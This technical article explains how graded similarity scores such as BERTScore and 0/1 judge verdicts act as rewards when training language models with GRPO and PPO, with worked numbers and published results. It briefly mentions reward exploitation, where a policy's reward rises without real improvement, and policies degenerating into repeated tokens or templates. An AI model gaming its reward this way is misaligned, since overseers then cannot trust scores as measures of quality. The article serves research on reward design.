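# Graded similarity scores and 0/1 judgements as rewards for training language models

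## How a reward changes a language model, and the case for graded similarity

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. A training program gives the model a question, collects one or more answers, assigns each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The reward is the program's only information about which answers are good, so the choice of reward largely determines what the model learns.

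A program can check the answer to a sum and return 1 or 0. It can't check open-ended writing this way, because an explanation or a line of dialogue can be right in many wordings, and better or worse by degrees. Trainers can instead ask a judge, either a person or another language model, to pass or fail each answer. Or they can give each answer a graded score for its similarity to a reference answer, a text they consider good. BERTScore, for example, computes such a score by matching the words of two texts using vectors from a pretrained language model. Several research groups prefer graded similarity.

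### From a score to an update

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible answer. In the simplified training step in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the change in the model's parameters is proportional to a number for how good the answer was, times the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. A positive number raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't have to be differentiable, and a person's opinion can be used in the same way as a formula.

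The raw reward is a poor multiplier, however. If every answer scores between 0.7 and 0.9, the update makes every sampled answer more likely, so its direction depends heavily on which answers were sampled. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that question. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the answer did than usual. Lambert shows that subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

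Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which many early systems of this kind used, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token. PPO also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot on a single batch of answers.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses the group as its own baseline:

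A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the advantage, which is the same for every token of the answer. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the reference answer is "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." The policy writes four answers, which receive the following made-up similarity scores.

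| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is more dense than liquid water." | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| B. "Freezing makes water expand, so ice is less dense." | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| C. "A block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water." | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| D. "Ice floats because it is cold." | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so A's advantage is 0.3 / 0.224, or 1.34. The update pushes A up three times as hard as B, even though A has the physics backwards, and pushes C down even though C is correct.

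Only the order and relative spacing of the scores matter in this formula. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't affect the advantages because the change cancels out in the fraction. Scores of 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 would give exactly the advantages in the table. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

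Repeated updates can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, and a high reward is no guarantee that it has gone anywhere good, since the reward only stands in for what people want. The standard restraint is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie apart. For each answer, take the logarithm of the probability under the policy divided by the probability under the starting model, then average over the answers that the policy writes. The result is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

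average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where a larger β ties the policy more tightly to its origin. Suppose the starting model chooses between two one-word answers at 50:50 and training has moved the policy to 90:10. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty comes to about 0.015.

PPO-style training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it elsewhere in the objective, so the advantages depend on the rewards alone. Lambert reports that training for reasoning often omits the penalty, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools, leaves it out of its objective. Without the penalty, the reward has more influence over the final policy.

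### Where rewards come from

A programmatic check compares an answer with a known result. *SWE-RL* (2025), which trained a Llama 3 model to repair software, tried a strict check that gave a reward of 1 if the model's patch exactly matched the known correct patch and 0 otherwise.

People can judge answers that no program can check, but they are too slow to rate every answer during training. *DeepSeekMath* had about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers for each question it used, so a single pass through the set would need more than nine million ratings. Developers usually solve this with a reward model, a separate network that learns to score new answers from comparisons people made in advance between pairs of answers. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that became the template for this approach, used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Reward models can also learn from other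 signals, and some keep learning while the policy trains, as in *Cooper* (2025).

A model judge is a language model given instructions, called a judge prompt, that describe what to look for and what form the reply should take, such as a verdict or a mark. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the judge prompt lists four weighted criteria drawn from subject specialists' explanations. The reward combines the judge's mark with a score computed from the passages that a search returns.

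Similarity scores need a reference answer and a fixed procedure for comparing texts with it. Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share, while newer ones compare vectors that a pretrained network assigns to the texts. The idea of training on such scores is several years old. *BERTScore* (2019) proposed its metric for evaluation but also suggested using it in a training loss, and *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) described software that offered BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as ready-made rewards. More recent papers use similarity scores as rewards in GRPO. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) trains a model to speak as film characters, and one of its four reward components is the BERTScore between the model's line and the reference line. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone,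 Marino Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to explain questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. It converts each whole explanation into a single vector and rewards a small angle between the vectors of the model's explanation and a tutor's.

### Scale and source

These rewards differ in how fine the scale is and in where the score comes from. The two differences are independent, as the table shows. Its "fixed metric" column covers programmatic checks and similarity scores, and its "judge" column covers people, prompted models and reward models, whose scores are all based on an opinion of quality.

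| | Fixed metric | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | Exact match with the correct patch, in *SWE-RL* | A pass-or-fail verdict, or a reward model's score turned into 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, in *Cooper* |
| Graded | BERTScore against the reference line, in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* | A model's mark on four weighted criteria, in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* |

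BERTScore and a 0/1 judge differ in both the scale of the reward and its source. If a policy trained on BERTScore turns out better than one trained on a judge's verdicts, the cause could be the graded scale, the different source, or both.

The ice example shows how to separate the two. A competent judge would pass B and C and fail A and D. An intermediate reward, the similarity score thresholded at 0.6, gives 1 to A and B and 0 to the others. The advantages are as follows.

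| Answer | Graded similarity | Similarity cut at 0.6 | 0/1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +0.45 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −0.45 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1.34 | −1 | −1 |

Cutting the score changes only the scale of the reward. A and B become equal, as do C and D, but the policy still moves towards the wording of the reference. Replacing the cut score with the judge changes only the source of the reward, and A and C swap rewards. Comparing graded similarity directly with the judge would mix the two effects.

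Some published experiments change only the scale of the reward or only its source. *SWE-RL* compared its exact-match reward with a graded measure of how much of the patch text agreed, and the graded version improved repairs more. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, used a reward model's estimate of the probability that an answer beats a reference answer, first as a graded reward and then as a discrete one. The discrete version did better, and reward exploitation (a rising reward without the improvement it should measure) began later. The two experiments differ in task as well as source, so their conflicting results have more than one possible explanation, but a finding about scale with one source cannot be assumed to hold with the other. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, kept the scale graded and changed the source, training some policies on BLEU and others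 on a reward model.

### The case for graded similarity

The argument for replacing a 0/1 judge with a graded similarity score depends on five premises, the last of which is usually unstated.

1. A graded score separates answers that a 0/1 verdict ties. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so two answers with the same verdict give it no reason to prefer either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, pictures a 0/1 reward as two flat plateaus with a cliff between them, and a graded reward as a slope. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) makes the related point that the quality of open-ended answers "lies on a spectrum". The exact-match run in *SWE-RL* is an extreme case. Its average reward was still about zero when training ended, because the model hardly ever reproduced a patch exactly and its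 near misses earned nothing.

2. A similarity score has no judge prompt. A model judge works from written instructions, and someone has to decide what those instructions say. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), which asked model judges to grade how similar two documents were, had to settle on a definition of similarity and on descriptions for four bands of the scale. It then tested variants, including one without the bands and one that prescribed a mathematical scoring function. BERTScore takes two texts and no instructions, so there is no wording to which it could be sensitive.

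3. Graded similarity gives steadier updates than a 0/1 reward, and steadier than a mixed reward, which adds or alternates 0/1 and graded parts. Unsteady training means that successive updates push the policy in opposing directions. The signs are swings in the reward, in the size of the policy's steps, or in its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible words. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 with PPO on a colour-mixing task. Under a reward for vector similarity, entropy settled into a moderate band. Under a 0/1 reward for correct answers, it swung between near-collapse and wide diffusion. The claim about mixed rewards draws on *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025), which compared 0/1, continuous and hybrid rewards for mathematical reasoning. The continuous reward had the highest stability score, 0.911, although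 the 0/1 reward produced the better performance.

4. Similarity tracks quality well enough. A smooth slope is only useful if it leads somewhere worth going, and *What Broke & Why* accordingly attaches a condition to its preference for graded rewards: the thing measured should be the goal itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) defends vector similarity on the ground that it treats paraphrases as equally valid. The most direct figures come from Chang and colleagues, who checked automatic scores against users' choices between two models' answers on 889 prompts. BLEU, with five model-written references, agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 77.6% according to its detailed results, while always picking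 the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. BERTScore, with one reference, came close to BLEU. "Well enough" also allows for price, since BLEU ran up to 48 times faster than a smaller reward model.

5. Judges cannot supply a usable graded score. The premises about ties and steadiness favour a graded scale, and a judge who gave marks out of ten would have one too. To conclude that similarity should replace the judge, and not simply that the judge should give marks, one has to assume that the marks would be no good. Pappone and colleagues come close to stating this. They accept that model judges can return numerical scores, but they describe those scores as often biased, brittle and even miscalibrated. If the assumption fails, the remaining advantages of a similarity score over a graded judge are its lower cost and its freedom from a judge prompt.

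## What BERTScore and other similarity scores measure

A similarity score is computed by a fixed procedure, so a trainer can work out much of what it will reward before training starts. BERTScore compares a reference answer with a candidate answer, which in training comes from the policy.

### BERTScore step by step

An encoder, a pretrained network such as BERT, turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding sentence as well as on the token. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, searched half a million sentences for the vectors closest to the word "bank". Starting from a sentence about getting money, they found other sentences about money, and starting from one about swimming, they found rivers and canals. Different words can also have similar vectors. For example, the neighbours of "lowers" included "sinks"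 and "descends".

BERTScore compares two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the vectors' inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / 25, or 0.96.

BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. Suppose the candidate has two tokens and the reference has three, with these made-up cosine similarities.

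| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Best match | 0.90 | 0.80 | |

Recall averages each reference token's highest similarity to any candidate token, so it falls when the candidate leaves something out. Precision averages each candidate token's highest similarity to any reference token, so it falls when the candidate adds something the reference lacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and is the number people usually mean by "BERTScore".

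recall = (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.767

precision = (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85

F1 = 2 × 0.85 × 0.767 / (0.85 + 0.767) = 0.806

This matching is called greedy because each token matches the most similar token in the other text, even if another token already matches it. Here, reference tokens 1 and 3 both match candidate token 1. The formula also ignores token order, so word order affects the score only through the context encoded in the vectors.

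BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight. The weight, called inverse document frequency, is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain the token. A token found in half of the references gets 0.69, and a token found in one reference in a hundred gets 4.61. If reference tokens 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.69 and token 3 has a weight of 4.61, recall drops from 0.767 to 0.658, because the badly matched token now counts most in the average. The weighting helps with names and technical terms, but it works against "not", which gets a low weight because it is common, even when it changes the meaning a lot.

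The last step, also optional, is baseline rescaling. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores occupy a much narrower band. *BERTScore* therefore estimates a baseline b by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web, and replaces each score s with

(s − b) / (1 − b)

With an illustrative b of 0.70, the F1 of 0.806 becomes 0.354. A typical pair of unrelated sentences now scores about 0, and identical texts still score 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and the paper recommends it only because it makes the scores easier to read.

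The paper tested BERTScore mainly on ranking translation systems. Across 16 German-to-English systems, each system's average BERTScore had a correlation of 0.999 with human ratings, against 0.971 for BLEU. Across five Turkish-to-English systems, the correlations were 0.499 for BERTScore and 0.657 for BLEU. However, averaging over a whole test set smooths out mistakes on single sentences, and GRPO can't rely on such an average because it compares a few answers to one question. The paper also found that BERTScore beat existing metrics on single sentences, which is more relevant to using it as a reward.

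### Word overlap and whole-text vectors

BLEU counts exact matches between sequences of words. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference, counting each occurrence in the reference at most once. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that list divided by the length of the reference is recall, and divided by the length of the candidate it is precision. The usual score is again F1.

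Neither score recognises synonyms. In an example from *BERTScore*, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Even so, in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, BLEU matched users' preferences almost as often as a large reward model did.

Another kind of score represents each text as a single vector and takes the cosine of the two vectors. Pappone and colleagues used it for exam explanations, and *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* used it to teach a model Tibetan. A whole-text cosine doesn't pair up tokens, so a paraphrase can score well even if it differs from the reference in length and in every word. For the same reason, a trainer can't trace a surprising score to a particular word.

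The similarity scores here depend on how the encoder was trained. The Tibetan project adapted its encoder on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, pulling the vectors of translations together and pushing them away from other sentences in the same training batch. Those other sentences are usually about something else, so this training does little to teach the encoder to separate a sentence from a near copy that contradicts it. But when the project checked its encoder on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence, the more equivalent pairs received higher scores.

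### The first BERT-based rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to summarise news, using BERTScore instead of ROUGE-L as the reward. Each update compared a sampled summary's score with that of a baseline summary. On Gigaword, a set of one-sentence summaries, training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L from 40.77 to 42.73 but lowered BERTScore from 65.78 to 61.46. Training on BERTScore alone raised ROUGE-L to 41.73 and BERTScore to 67.06.

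Crowd workers also preferred the BERTScore model's summaries to those of a standard model trained with both a ROUGE-L reward and imitation of the reference summaries. On the longer summaries of the CNN/Daily Mail set, they found the BERTScore model's output more fluent in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 22.03% for the BERTScore model and 66.82% for the standard model. The BERTScore model was also trained without the imitation term, but workers preferred a version that kept the term by a similar margin on fluency.

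Schmidt and Hofmann tried a harder task a year later, training a network to write sentences with no prompt. Their reward compared each word's vector with typical vectors for that word in a large corpus. Used alone, this reward led the network to repeat punctuation and common function words, so they mixed it with BLEU, giving it a weight of 0.25. The mixture produced more natural sentences than BLEU alone. Perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of how poorly that model predicts a text, was 118 for the mixture, 224 for BLEU alone and 111 for real sentences.

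However, the network relied on a few safe templates. Direct speech appeared in 95% of its sentences, compared with 40% of the real ones. The figure was 99% with BLEU alone, so the vectors did not cause the collapse into templates. The paper attributes it to the reinforcement learning method.

### Negations, numbers and paraphrases

A reward must be higher for a correct paraphrase than for a wrong answer that reuses the reference's wording. The word-overlap scores below use the reference "The patient should take five tablets each day" and ignore punctuation.

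| Candidate | Correct | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient should not take five tablets each day." | No | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| "The patient should take nine tablets each day." | No | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| "The right daily dose is five pills." | Yes | 0 | 0.27 |

Both scores get the order badly wrong. The paraphrase and the reference share only the words "the" and "five". They have no two-word sequence in common, which alone makes BLEU zero.

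BERTScore narrows the gap because it can match "pills" with "tablets". Whether it closes the gap depends on the cosines. Suppose the eight words that the negated sentence shares with the reference match their counterparts at 0.95, a little below 1 because the context has changed, and the best match for "not" is 0.60. Recall is then 0.95, precision is (8 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 9, or 0.911, and F1 is 0.930. The paraphrase would need an F1 above 0.930 to score higher, which would be hard to reach when "right" and "dose" have no counterpart in the reference. In a longer sentence, "not" would lower the score even less. With 99 shared words at the same cosine, F1 would be 0.948.

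A negation can also lower the score by shifting the vectors of the words around it. Schmidt and Hofmann replaced one random word in each of 64,000 sentences and found that the vectors moved noticeably across about seven words. BERTScore is therefore sensitive to context, but nothing in the procedure makes a word that reverses the meaning shift the surrounding vectors further than a harmless word like "usually" does.

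A changed number is probably even harder to detect. Encoders such as BERT learn mostly by predicting hidden words from their context, and "five" and "nine" fit the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar. If the similarity between those two words is 0.85 and the other seven words match at 0.95, the sentence with the wrong dose scores 0.938. The same reasoning applies to "more" and "less", the only words that differed between the wrong answer about ice and its reference.

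These cosines are illustrative, but Li and colleagues give measured scores for some real headlines. Two of the headlines differ only in whether a cyclist "takes" or "wins" victory, and the reference has "takes". Changing "takes" to "wins" lowers ROUGE-L from 81.79 to 70.10, but lowers BERTScore only from 91.56 to 91.41. In another pair, a share index is "down" or "drops", and the reference has "falls". ROUGE-L gives both headlines 45.62, but BERTScore gives the grammatical one, with "drops", 73.92 and the other 70.03. Supporters of graded similarity scores hope for this kind of distinction between answers that a cruder score ties.

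A third headline shows the opposite. The article says that finance ministers urged Swedes to vote yes to adopting the euro, and the reference headline ends in "vote yes to euro". A candidate ending in "vote yes to euro euro" scored 95.05, while one ending in "vote yes to adopting euro", which is accurate and better English, scored 90.38. The repetition lowered the score little because the second "euro" can match the same reference token as the first, while "adopting" has no close match in the reference.

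*BERTScore* tested its metric on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and found it more robust than other metrics. Many of those metrics count shared words, so a metric can outperform them on PAWS and still give a wrong answer a high score.

### BERTScore and a judge on Greek examinations

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) used both BERTScore and a model judge to score four language models' answers to open-ended questions from Greek exams. Of these questions, 221 came from entrance exams for selective schools and 891 from the national university entrance exams. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, compared each answer with a reference solution, following marking instructions for the subject, and awarded 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The table gives the averages as percentages.

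| Model | School exams, BERTScore | School exams, judge | University exams, BERTScore | University exams, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |

BERTScore's eight averages all fall between 64 and 71, while the judge's range from 31 to 84. On the school exams, both methods rank the four models in the same order, so they differ only in scale. On the university exams, the order differs too, and rescaling BERTScore can't correct that. The judge ranks Qwen first, but BERTScore ranks it last, behind a Llama model that received less than half Qwen's mark from the judge.

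BERTScore can give a wrong answer a good score, as it did on one mathematics question. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some of his, after which she has twice as many as before and he has three more than she has. The task is to find how many each had at the start, which is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia. Llama wrote that Orpheus had 15 and Hypatia 12, with no working. The judge gave this answer 0.0, and BERTScore gave it about 0.70.

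The reference solution helps explain the score because it includes the working, which mentions 15 and 12 as the numbers of candies after the exchange. Nearly every word and number in Llama's answer therefore has a match somewhere in the reference. The score of 0.70 is higher than the average mathematics BERTScore of three of the four models on these exams, including Gemma, whose mathematics answers the judge gave 87%.

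Kyriazi and colleagues describe the judge as occasionally lenient, and it gave 0.25 to an answer about Ancient Greek grammar that missed the question entirely. The study compares the two automatic scores with each other rather than with examiners' marks, so the judge's averages may be inaccurate. However, anyone can check the arithmetic in the candy answer without relying on the judge.

### Compressed scores in training

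A narrow range of scores does not in itself weaken the training signal in GRPO, because only the order and relative spacing of the scores affect the advantages. Baseline rescaling therefore doesn't change them. But GRPO also enlarges meaningless differences. If the scores of four equally good paraphrases are spaced a thousandth of a point apart, the highest-scoring one still gets an advantage of +1.34.

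The range does matter when the reward is combined with another term on a fixed scale. In PPO-style training, which subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, rescaling with b = 0.70 makes differences in reward 3.3 times as large, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. It also matters when a trainer adds the raw similarity score to another reward with a wider range.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* combines BERTScore with three other rewards. It uses BERTScore without baseline rescaling or rare-word weighting, and clips the F1 to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping only replaces negative scores with 0, and BERTScore is rarely negative without rescaling, so the scores still fall in a narrow range. The method then standardises each of the four rewards separately within the group, as GRPO does with a single reward, and adds up the results with fixed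 weights. This keeps BERTScore's narrow range from reducing its influence relative to rewards with wider ranges.

A malformed answer shrinks the differences between the standardised scores of the valid answers in its group. The method gives a missing answer a similarity of 0. In a group with scores of 0, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, the standardised values are −1.73, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63. Without the 0, the three valid answers would have received −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

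The project's results give some reason not to weight BERTScore too heavily. With the project's chosen reward weights, the trained model averaged 73.13 on three measures of role-play quality marked by a model judge, up from 69.17 for the untrained model. Weights of 1.2 for BERTScore and 1.0 for the other three rewards lowered the average to 70.26. The paper attributes the drop to the model being pushed towards surface-level matching with the reference line. That is plausible, but the main results come from single training runs, and the ablations remove the visual and reasoning rewards but never BERTScore, so BERTScore's own contribution is unknown.

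*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* changes the score itself. If s is the whole-text cosine and τ is a threshold for minimally adequate answers, set at a level that the policy reached before reinforcement learning, the similarity reward is

R = 0 if s ≤ τ

R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

Above the threshold, this is the same formula as baseline rescaling, with τ in place of b. Below it, every answer gets 0, which does change the advantages. With an illustrative τ of 0.55, the effect on four answers is as follows.

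| Cosine | Advantage from the cosine | Reward after the threshold | Advantage after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.60 | +0.45 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.70 | +1.34 | 0.333 | +1.63 |

The threshold τ concentrates the update on the best answer and stops ranking the poor ones, whose differences may be mostly noise. But it also brings back some of the ties that a graded reward is meant to avoid. If every answer in a group scores below τ, the group gets no learning signal from the similarity reward.

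The full reward was 1.5 times this term, plus 1 if the answer was in the right script or 0 if it mixed languages. The script check is necessary because the multilingual encoder gives a Chinese phrase and its Tibetan translation similar vectors, so an answer that mixes the two can still score well. The project first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 5,000 examples and then applied GRPO. In translation between Tibetan and Chinese, the average cosine rose from 0.559 to 0.716 and BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452. In writing Tibetan headlines, the cosine rose from 0.577 to 0.640 and ROUGE-L from 0.220 to 0.253.

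Ordinary fine-tuning on all the reference texts scored higher than GRPO on these measures, even on the cosine similarity that GRPO training was meant to raise. Its cosine was 0.828 for translation and 0.650 for headlines. A GPT-5.2 judge preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and GRPO's in 33.5%. For headlines, it preferred GRPO's by 51.2% to 35.1%, although they were slightly less similar to the references. A headline can be good in many ways that a single reference doesn't cover, and the cosine evidently didn't measure the qualities the judge preferred. GRPO's clearer benefit was that the model forgot less. After translation training, the GRPO model scored 46.97 on a Chinese reading test, against 41.82 for the fine-tuned model.

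The project also compared rewards on the translation task, using the average cosine as the yardstick.

| Reward | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Cosine and script check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, cosine and script check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and cosine, no script check | 0.231 |

The metric favours the cosine reward because that run trained on the same quantity the table reports. The last row is more informative. Without the script check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and the average cosine ended far below its starting value of 0.559. None of these runs removed the threshold, so they don't show whether the rescaling helped.

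## What a 0/1 reward does to a training update

Similarity scores can rank a wrong answer above a right one, but a trainer might accept some of these errors if 0/1 rewards had worse faults. Advocates of graded similarity claim that 0/1 rewards leave out information and make updates erratic. Both claims depend partly on arithmetic, which we can check before turning to the experiments.

### How often a group ties

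Suppose the policy passes a question with probability p, and GRPO samples eight answers independently. All eight pass with probability p^8 and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8. The chance of a tied group, from which the policy learns nothing, is therefore

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

The table gives this chance for groups of eight, and the matching figures for groups of 4 and 64.

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
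|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |

Ties are rare on questions of medium difficulty and common on very hard or very easy ones, so the policy's average pass rate alone doesn't show how often groups tie. If the policy has a 50% chance of passing each question, 0.8% of groups of eight tie. If it has a 1% chance on half of the questions and a 99% chance on the other half, its average pass rate is still 50%, but 92% of groups tie.

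When all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the update is zero. That is correct if the answers are equally good, but it loses information if they differ in quality, as when a near miss and a wild guess both fail. A group with both passes and failures can lose the same kind of information, because every pass in it gets the same advantage.

### When the lost information matters

Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, measured the effect of this lost information in a setting where only the scale of the reward changed. They used GRPO to train a model that looks at computer-generated images and marks them from 0 to 10. If the model's mark is s and the reference mark is t, the graded reward is

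R = 1 − 2 × |s − t| / 10

When the reference mark is 7, a mark of 8 earns a reward of 0.8 and a mark of 3 earns 0.2. The 0/1 version gives 1 only for the correct mark, so both marks earn 0. A variant of the method compares two images and chooses the better one. The table shows rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100, for the two marking tests and percentage accuracy for the comparison test.

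| Test | Graded reward | 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overall image quality | 58.74 | 47.25 |
| Faithfulness to the text prompt | 69.03 | 61.03 |
| Choosing the better of two images | 66.07 | 65.19 |

The 58.74 may belong to a different model. Elsewhere in the paper, 58.74 is the score of a version with an extra round of training, and the plain version scores 58.13. If so, the gap would be 10.9 points instead of 11.5, which is still large. The gap in the comparison test is much smaller. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the task has only three possible outcomes (one image, the other, or a tie), which leaves less room for near misses.

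This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a graded reward than from a 0/1 reward from the same source. However, the task suits grading unusually well. The correct output is a number, so its distance from the reference is the size of the error. If the correct mark is 7, a mark of 8 is a smaller error than a mark of 3. A text's distance from a reference answer does not necessarily measure how wrong the text is. In the Greek exam question about candies, for example, a wrong answer with no working scored about 0.70 on BERTScore.

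### Avoiding ties by choosing questions

A trainer can also reduce ties while keeping the 0/1 reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system based on GRPO, drops every question on which the sampled answers all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. In its training runs, the number of questions with a perfect pass rate kept rising, which without the filter leaves fewer useful questions in each batch and makes the updates noisier. Training reached the same performance faster with the filter.

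The filter requires more sampling. With eight answers per group, it takes on average about 1.0 groups to get one with both right and wrong answers at a pass rate of 50%, 1.8 at 90%, 3.0 at 5% and 13 at 1%. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the longest answers usually determine how long a batch takes to generate.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less favourable results. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which runs with the filter improved less than runs without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a question's correct answers and leave only the inferior ones. That doesn't match the procedure in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops whole groups of answers, so the cause is unclear.

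A stronger objection, from *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that the filter mostly discards the hardest and easiest questions because it uses the same group size for every question, so training concentrates on a narrow range of difficulty in between. The paper instead samples more answers to hard questions. For a question with a 5% pass rate, going from 8 answers to 64 lowers the chance that they all get the same reward from 66% to 4%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions.

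*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that filtering also biases the remaining advantages. Suppose the policy answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer's true advantage is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. But every group of eight that survives the filter contains at least one failure, so its average reward tends to be too low, and the correct answers in these groups have an average advantage of 0.17. The paper shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

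A trainer can also create a contrast artificially by adding made-up answers with a reward of 0 to a group whose real answers are all correct. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that each real answer's advantage is +0.33 with eight real answers and one made-up answer, and +0.97 with eight of each. But the real answers still all get the same reward, and the paper reports that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

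A trainer can filter out most tied groups without a graded score, though this takes more compute and introduces some bias. Filtering can't separate two answers with the same verdict, or find useful groups when the policy almost never passes. For example, it would have left the exact-match run in *SWE-RL* with very little to train on. A graded reward has an advantage in these cases, provided that its extra distinctions reflect quality.

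### How hard a lone success pushes

The claim that 0/1 rewards are unstable often starts from rare successes. If k of the G answers in a group pass, the mean reward is k/G, the standard deviation is √((k/G)(1 − k/G)), and GRPO's formula simplifies to

advantage of a pass = √((G − k) / k)

advantage of a failure = −√(k / (G − k))

For groups of eight, this gives the following advantages.

| Passes | Each pass | Each failure |
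|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

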